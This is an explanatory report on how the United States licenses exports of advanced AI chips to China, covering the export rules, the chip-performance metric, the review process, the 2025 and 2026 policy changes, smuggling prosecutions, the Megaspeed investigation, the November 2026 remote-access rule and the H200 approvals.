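# Refusing or reviewing chip export licences for China, and the problem of military-civil fusion

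## How the United States licenses chip exports to China

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. A company that wants to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China needs one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS can refuse almost all applications or judge each buyer and use separately, and American policy has moved between these approaches since 2022. Under either approach, BIS has to take into account military-civil fusion, China's state strategy for sharing technology, firms, facilities and money between its civilian economy and its military.

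### Dual-use items and the law

A dual-use item is a product, piece of software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are a clear example, because a data centre can use the same processors to recommend films, train a chatbot or plan military logistics. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for companies that trade with China, lists military decision-making, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming among the uses of advanced AI that concern US officials.

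The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that determine which of these items need a licence, and for which destinations, buyers and uses. They cover purely civilian goods and some exclusively military ones as well as dual-use items, while the State Department controls most weapons under separate regulations (BIS, 2019). The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of item a classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, mostly low-technology consumer products, usually do not need a licence.

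The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, including when a buyer re-exports it to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. They also apply to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. This is especially important for chips because factories in Taiwan make many of the processors that American firms design.

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased some chip sales to China that January, was issued under the Act and summarises its main powers, which are to list controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unauthorised exports. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce exercises these powers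 in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for public comment, so chip rules can take effect on the day they appear, as the January 2026 rule did. It also bars BIS from charging a fee for considering or issuing a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites that ban as potentially relevant to the government's decision to take a share of the proceeds from licensed chip sales.

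### Licence requirements and review policies

A licence requirement sets out when an exporter must ask permission, and a licence review policy is the published standard officials use to decide whether to grant it. News reports often confuse the two, calling a chip "banned" when the exporter needs a licence, or "allowed" when officials have only become willing to consider granting one.

An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is and where it is going. The Commerce Control List gives the reasons for controlling an item, and a chart shows which countries those reasons cover. An exporter may also need a licence because of how the item will be used or who will use it. Any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, however ordinary, needs a licence if the exporter knows that a Chinese military-intelligence body will receive it. Most sales to a company on the Entity List,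 the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign parties that it considers a national security or foreign policy risk, also need a licence.

BIS requires a licence to send one class of items to any country in the world, but the way officials review applications depends on the destination. The class includes some quantum-computing equipment and the technology for making a new type of transistor. Officials presume they will approve applications for a group of allied and partner countries, and presume they will refuse those for China and other countries of concern. For most of the remaining countries, they start with no presumption.

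The EAR contain a range of such policies, from near-automatic approval to near-automatic refusal:

| Review policy | Officials' starting point | Example in the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| General policy of approval | Approve if the sale meets the stated conditions | National security items for civil end users and civil end uses in China |
| Presumption of approval | Approve unless there is a strong reason not to | Quantum-computing equipment for allied countries |
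| Case-by-case review | No default; weigh the item, the buyer and the use | Missile-related items, judged by their likely contribution to missile proliferation |
| Presumption of denial | Refuse unless the applicant overcomes a strong default | Items that would make a material contribution to Chinese weapons systems |
| Policy of denial | Refuse | Spacecraft and related items for China |

The term "case-by-case" can describe how officials review applications as well as a policy with no default outcome. For some countries of concern, for example, the general policy is to approve an application when BIS finds "on a case-by-case basis" that the items are for civilian use. When an application for a national security item meets the criteria of several policies, officials apply the most restrictive one.

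China appears in the table under both approval and denial because the outcome depends on what the review finds. For every application to export to China under the national security controls, officials assess the risk that the item will reach a military user or serve a military use. They consider whether the item suits the stated purpose, whether any party has taken part in military work or unlawful procurement, and whether US officials have been able to inspect the parties. They also consider "government strategies and policies that support the diversion of exports" from civil to military use, a description that plainly fits military-civil fusion. Advanced AI chips have a separate, stricter policy. The default for China is a presumption of denial, but the January 2026 rule lifted that presumption for chips below certain performance ceilings.

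### End user, end use and diversion

Each of these judgements depends on the item's end user and end use. The end user is the party that finally receives or operates the item, not a freight company or distributor that handles it on the way. The end use is what that party does with it. Diversion is the movement of an item to a user, use or place that the licence or the rules do not allow.

Suppose that BIS licenses a cloud-computing company in Shanghai to buy chips for commercial customers. The company could divert some of the chips by reselling them to a military research institute. It could also keep them all and use them for a weapons programme, which would change the end use without moving the hardware. Remote access, which means renting computing time over a network, complicates matters further because the company that operates a chip may not be the one whose programs run on it.

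### Measuring a chip

The rules for AI chips also depend on how powerful a chip is, which BIS measures by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by their bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number in a calculation. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score simply by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

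Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 policy, gives a worked example. Nvidia's published specifications list a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the headline speed by skipping zeros in the data. BIS counts ordinary "dense" calculations, for which the speed is half as high:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

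1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The same calculation with 16-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers with twice as many bits. The H200's TPP is therefore about three-quarters of the January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000.

BIS also applies the measure to whole data centres. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, chips going into a data centre need a licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It would take 758 H200s to exceed this threshold.

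### One application from filing to decision

An American chip company that wants to sell H200s to the cloud company in Shanghai files an application that describes the chips, names the parties to the sale and states the end use. For most listed items worth more than $50,000, the Chinese importer must also obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the US Commerce Department. Applications for AI chips must also include purchase orders, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An applicant that wants case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule must add certifications on matters such as US supply, security at the receiving site and independent testing.

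BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, gives the bureau nine days after registering an application in its electronic system to check the classification, ask for missing information and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. BIS staff consider the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain kinds. Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation, while Defense and State both follow items that the United States controls for regional stability, including advanced chips. Interagency groups chaired by the State Department advise on applications that raise missile, nuclear, or chemical and biological weapons concerns.

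Each department has 30 days from referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation it relies on. If a department sends no properly supported recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. These rules apply whatever the review policy for the chip.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body whose chair hears their recommendations and decides alone. The applicant may present information in person at an open session. A department that objects to the chair's decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must sign that appeal. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review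 Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs and which also votes. A department that loses there can take the case to the President, but its head must make the request in writing. The need for increasingly senior signatures probably discourages departments from taking routine disputes far.

The time limits at each stage add up as follows:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's initial processing | 9 | 9 |
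| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The total matches the limit in the regulations, which require officials to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. Cases can take much longer because the 90 days exclude time when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer questions, US officials are carrying out a properly requested check on the buyer, or the State Department is seeking assurances from a foreign government. BIS describes the 14 days for the Operating Committee chair's decision as an average. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year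 Update* (2026), another law firm's survey, reports that BIS processed applications more slowly on average over this period, citing staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, says that a company learns the decision on its application but not the details of the concerns each department raised. This makes it harder for exporters to predict how officials will treat a later sale, even one to the same buyer.

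An application can end in four ways:

- **Approved.** The licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the application describes. It is void from the start if the applicant made a false or misleading statement to obtain it, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.
- **Approved with conditions.** BIS may restrict what the buyer can do with the item, and the exporter must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. BIS can propose conditions during the review, and the clock stops while the applicant considers them.
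- **Denied.** BIS first sends a notice of its intent to deny, with the legal basis, any changes that might alter the decision and, as far as national security and foreign policy permit, its specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.
- **Returned without action.** BIS sends back an application if it cannot correct a crucial deficiency, and any resubmission starts a new clock. It also returns an application when the sale needs no licence. Neither counts as a refusal.

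### Changes in chip policy towards China

Some of the main changes since 2022 came through published rules and others through decisions about particular companies. Miller & Chevalier note that the April 2025 restrictions applied to certain firms' chips. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed course three months later, assuring Nvidia that it could resume shipments of the H20, a chip it had designed to fit earlier US limits. President Trump announced the opening to H200 exports to China more than five weeks before BIS issued a rule to carry it out, according to an account on the legal news site JD Supra.

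BIS also does not always write the rules it issues. In its announcement (2026), BIS described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, meaning that it is already in force while BIS collects comments on it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

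| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. | Commerce Department |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to chips that Nvidia had modified for China. | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | The administration halts H20 sales by requiring Nvidia to obtain a licence. | Becher; Congressional Research Service |
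| July 2025 | The administration assures Nvidia that it can resume H20 shipments. | Becher |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that the US will allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee. | JD Supra |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. | BIS |
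| 19 November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to chips for data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, and to chip exports to five more countries. | Morrison Foerster |

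## Presumption of denial and the routes around it

Until October 2022, whether an American company could sell powerful processors to China depended mainly on the buyer. The EAR's military end-user rule requires licences for sales to foreign armed forces and to firms that support military uses, and the Entity List restricts sales to other buyers by name. In 2015, for example, BIS listed four Chinese institutions involved in supercomputing, which cut them off from Intel processors that other Chinese customers could still buy. A buyer that hid its military work therefore had a good chance of getting the chips.

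### From the buyer to the destination

The October 2022 rule required exporters to get a licence to send an advanced AI chip to anyone in China, whether a missile laboratory or an online retailer, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted sales for use in supercomputers, sales to certain companies on the Entity List and sales of some chipmaking equipment, according to a 2024 BIS document reproduced on FR Tracker.

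BIS justified the controls by pointing to what AI could do for China's armed forces and security services. The 2024 document cites a US intelligence assessment that China is pursuing AI for mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons platforms". Military-civil fusion explains why BIS would refuse to license sales even to a retailer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that the US government no longer believed chips could be sold to Chinese companies without also reaching the military, so it chose to stop sales to both.

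If officials refuse chip licences for the whole of China, they do not have to decide whether a Chinese buyer has military ties, whether its stated end use is true, or whether it will keep its promises after delivery. They still have to know whether a chip is powerful enough to need a licence, where it is really going and who owns the company receiving it.

Ownership mattered from the start because foreign companies run large chip factories in China, such as Samsung's memory chip factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. When BIS announced the 2022 rule, it said it would apply a presumption of denial to chipmaking equipment for advanced Chinese-owned factories but decide case by case on equipment for factories owned by multinationals. It made a similar exception for buyers of advanced chips in China whose headquarters were in the United States or an allied country. The October 2023 rule added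 an exemption for chips for consumer applications, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad, which under a control on shipments to China alone could have bought the same chips for their offices in Singapore or Malaysia. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China.

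Under the headquarters test, a seller needs a licence to supply a Malaysian data-centre operator whose ultimate parent is a Chinese internet company, even if the Chinese company owns it through a Hong Kong holding company. The test does not apply if a Malaysian investor owns the operator and the Chinese company is only its largest customer. It also leaves out purchases inside the United States, and in November 2026 a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address gaps involving Chinese companies' US subsidiaries.

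For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test was still in force. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS was then asked whether the 2023 requirement still covered some of the controlled chips. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". Exporters therefore cannot rely on a buyer's physical location alone, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* points out. It was unclear how many chips had reached Chinese companies abroad in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to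 stop using those chips.

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of H200 exports to China but keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in most other places (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore face a stricter default when ordering H200s for its Malaysian subsidiary than when ordering them for Shanghai.

### Arguments for and against refusing almost every sale

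Refusing licences by default takes little administrative work. Sellers who expect to be turned down have little reason to apply, and officials can reject the applications they do receive without investigating each buyer in depth. The policy also does not require Chinese officials to admit US inspectors or vouch for buyers. Because the default is the same for every customer, sellers gain little by lobbying for an attractive one.

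In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to put refusal into law with the Secure and Feasible Exports Chips Act, which would have made the Commerce Department deny licences for the most advanced chips for 30 months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

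However, refusal gives companies a reason to lobby for a change in the rule itself, and a single success can open the market to many buyers at once, as the reversals on the H20 and H200 showed. Officials can also delay extending a rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that the Commerce Department spent a year putting off restrictions on remote access to chips, even though the Treasury pressed for action and President Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China.

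Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of broad refusal. In 2025 he called the chip controls a failure and argued that China's military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. If that is right, refusal mostly blocks harmless commercial sales. Nvidia stood to gain a great deal from those sales, but BIS now accepts part of his argument. Its November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

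Refusal also gives Chinese companies no reason to open their data centres to inspectors or turn down military work if they expect the same answer whatever they do. Those that still want the chips can look for a smuggler or rent computing power abroad. Critics add that American firms lose sales and Chinese chipmakers gain customers. The objection about harmless buyers is stronger if officials could identify those buyers, but military-civil fusion makes that difficult.

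### Resale and shell buyers

The simplest way around a refusal is to buy the chips through a third country. A distributor or server maker sells them to a company there, which resells them to a customer in China. US law still applies to the resale, but BIS can enforce it only if it finds out about the sale. The intermediary may be a shell company, set up mainly to place the order and hide the real customer. Shell companies are particularly useful for evading the headquarters test, because a seller that sees only a Singaporean or Malaysian owner may not realise that it needs a licence.

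The United States may be able to refuse licences without Beijing's help, but it needs other governments to help stop resale, and their laws differ from its own. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". It does act against fraud, and in February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud by false representation. The police can therefore pursue a buyer for lying about a server purchase, but not simply for breaking a US rule.

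Nobody has a direct count of the chips smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is public and fragmentary, including press accounts of smuggling deals. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in spring 2025. Because that figure is a minimum for a short period, it cannot confirm or refute the annual estimate.

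Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about individual schemes, but they cover only the ones that investigators found. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 defendants, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Four cases that the Justice Department announced in 2025 and 2026 show how much they vary in size:

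| Announced | Defendants | Alleged method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two people behind a California company | Shipping chips through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Four people, in a Florida case | Buying through a supposed property company and shipping through Malaysia and Thailand | More than $3.89 million in payments from China |
| December 2025 | A Texas businessman and his company, who pleaded guilty, and two other people | False labels and shipping papers | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports |
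| March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | Selling servers to a Southeast Asian company that sent them on to China | About $2.5 billion in servers |

The values are not directly comparable, because the Florida figure is money the defendants received, while the $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers. Prosecutors have not proved that this amount went to China. Even so, the Super Micro case is far larger than the other three combined, which suggests that one well-connected intermediary can move more than many small smugglers. Prosecutors say the defendants in that case also used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

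The Commerce and Justice departments also say that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers export control cases in general, so it is weak evidence of how many smuggled chips the government is catching.

### The Megaspeed case

The most prominent case still under investigation involves Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore with subsidiaries in Malaysia. The company bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Inquisitr cites by way of Axios. Investigators are looking at whether restricted chips went on to China.

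The US government has confirmed the main steps of its investigation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

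Singapore's police and customs service started their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Singapore complained that it had received limited help after asking in 2025 for information on US-based Super Micro, according to Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026).

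The most serious claims against Megaspeed remain allegations. Politico, as cited by Inquisitr, reported accusations that the company used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed also arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips destined for Chinese companies. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those orders would cover about 400,000 chips, while the $4 billion in chips that Megaspeed reportedly bought would amount to about 133,000. The accusation therefore fits the orders better than the purchases.

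Even the $12 billion figure would not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies might have used the chips in Malaysia. Renting out the chips' computing power from a Malaysian data centre was generally legal at the time, whereas sending them on to China without a licence would have broken US rules. Megaspeed says it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business". As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

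Some US authorities also suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese espionage. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy, and that US intelligence agencies were still trying to establish her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with her.

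Senior House Democrats also asked Lutnick for records on whether officials halted the investigation or passed it to the Justice Department, and set a deadline of 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In its public statement, the Justice Department does not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

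Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad because BIS had long held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reached that conclusion in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a licence.

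The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows this freedom. Its threshold of 12 million TPP applies to computing power provided to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion.

| Who has to act | What the rule requires | From when |
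|---|---|---|
| Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips | A licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will exceed the threshold for Chinese or other covered companies | 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that start exceeding the threshold later, with chips they already have | A licence for the change of use | 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that already exceeded the threshold before the rule | A licence to continue the service | Within 90 days of 19 November 2026, which is by 17 February 2027 |
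| Anyone sending advanced chips to one of the five countries, or transferring them within it | A licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements | 19 November 2026 |

BIS made the rule effective on publication, although some news reports said the whole rule would take effect after 90 days. The 90 days apply only to existing data-centre services, and certain shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period. The timetable is tight for existing data centres because officials can also take 90 days to decide an application, and longer if they stop the clock. Data centres that miss the deadline risk "future export restrictions".

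Licensing officials will review data-centre applications case by case, so the rule does not extend the presumption of denial to remote access. In effect, it brings back the questions about buyers that the 2022 rule was meant to avoid. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs, although a well-hidden shell customer could still pass these checks.

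The threshold leaves another gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s at each of three unconnected sites. Each site provides 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, but the company has 33.2 million in total. It could use the sites for separate jobs, but connecting them to train one large model would probably make them linked data centres, and the rule would then apply to their combined total.

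The rule for the five countries is less targeted, because a Malaysian-owned data centre needs licensed chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned competitor can qualify for the exemption. According to 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*, the former Malaysian deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming told Bloomberg that the tighter controls would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres, and he expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips.

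On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump described a much harsher policy. He said his administration would not let data centres go abroad, since China would end up with all of them, and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that sent them there. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials. The rule requires licences but does not ban overseas data centres. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements for advanced chips.

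## Case-by-case review under the 2026 rule, and what it approved

While BIS was trying to close the routes around its refusals, it was also approving some sales it used to refuse. By 11 May 2026, it had approved licences to sell Chinese companies 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD MI325X chips. That is about six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, although licensed deliveries had not yet begun.

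### Which chips qualify

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip for a user in China or Macau qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory. It often limits how quickly a chatbot can answer, because the chip must read large parts of the model from memory for each new word.

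The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just qualifies. AMD lists its speed as about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,920, and its bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit it. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

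These ceilings apply to individual chips. BIS also asks applicants to report a chip's memory capacity, peak power use and the speed of its connections to other chips, but does not limit any of these. The rule does not limit how many chips a buyer may link together.

The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip for Chinese customers that falls just below the ceilings, as it did with the H20 under earlier limits.

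A chip that meets these tests still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter supplies the required certifications or commits to supplying them before export. Because a commitment is enough, officials can approve a licence before they have seen all the certifications. If an application for these chips fits more than one review policy, officials apply the one in the January rule instead of the most restrictive.

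### Conditions on supply

The exporter has to show that the United States has enough of the product and that filling a Chinese order would not delay a US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. It must also show that sales to China would not take up foundry capacity (production time at contract chip factories) that would otherwise go to similar or more advanced chips for US users.

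A separate condition caps exports to China and Macau at 50% of US shipments of the same product. BIS measures both in TPP and counts from the time the chip first went to commercial customers in the United States. Every unit of a given model has the same TPP, so if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers by the time it applied, the cap would allow it to export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

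BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap serves that aim only loosely, because it leaves out chips that China makes itself, chips that smugglers bring in and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Conditions on military use

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, and the buyer may not give listed parties or military users remote access to the chips. The exclusions do not include the Defense Department's Section 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can qualify if it is not in one of the excluded groups.

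Most of the remaining conditions deal with remote access. The final recipient of the chips must have "Know Your Customer" procedures, which check who its customers are and what they do. The exporter must describe these procedures to BIS, along with the physical security at the site. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are based in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. This list cannot include customers who sign up after the application is submitted, so BIS has to rely on the Chinese company's own screening for them.

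Companies that rent out the chips must also control the AI models that customers train on them. They may not transfer a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, to any end user not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. They also may not give an excluded party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These promises could be hard to keep. Alibaba, for example, runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained such a model on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to break the first promise.

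### Laboratory tests and other checks

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another one.

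The tests can catch an exporter that ships a more powerful chip than it declared, but they provide no information about the buyer. The conditions as a whole address several different concerns:

| Condition | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Performance ceilings and laboratory tests | How advanced the chips are |
| Sufficient US supply and no diversion of foundry capacity | American customers' access to chips |
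| Cap at 50% of US shipments | The US lead in total computing power |
| No military or weapons use, and no listed parties | Military use |
| Customer screening, list of remote users and site security | Diversion and military use through remote access |
| Limits on sharing trained models | Military use of AI developed on the chips |

BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not require officials to visit a buyer before approving a licence. Much of the evidence about military use therefore comes from the Chinese customer, who gives it to Nvidia or AMD to pass on to BIS.

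BIS expected the easier policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and estimated that the changes would add 28.3 hours of paperwork. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems very low when each application has to cover supply, remote users and site security.

### Re-exports and the 25% charge

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports, which here include shipments straight from a factory abroad, keep the presumption of denial. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's and AMD's processors, so the companies have to bring the chips to the United States before shipping them to China to qualify for case-by-case review. The presumption of denial also still applies to transfers within China, such as when one Chinese company resells its H200s to another.

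Routing the chips through the United States also helps explain how the government collects its 25% share of H200 sales, a charge the BIS rule does not mention. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) describes the charge as a tariff on the value of H200s that pass through the country on their way to China. Because the chips have to enter the United States for testing, customs officers can collect the tariff on arrival.

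A tariff on imports may also avoid both the ban on licence fees and the US Constitution's prohibition of taxes on exports.

If each chip sells for $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500 per chip, or about $563 million on an order of 75,000. The tariff gives the US government a financial interest in approving sales but does nothing to stop chips from reaching the Chinese military.

### What BIS approved

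Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows their release when withholding them would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power to publish records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export chips to China. Its chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, called the release the most detailed in the Act's history.

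The records include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China since December, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. The approval share was therefore:

879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 = 25.5%, or about 26%

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the larger buyers and which company would supply each of them:

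| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Tencent, owner of WeChat | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company | 75,000 | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Kuaishou, a video app company | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | 8.5% |
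| Baidu, a search engine company | 43,000 | – | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | – | 4,000 | 0.5% |
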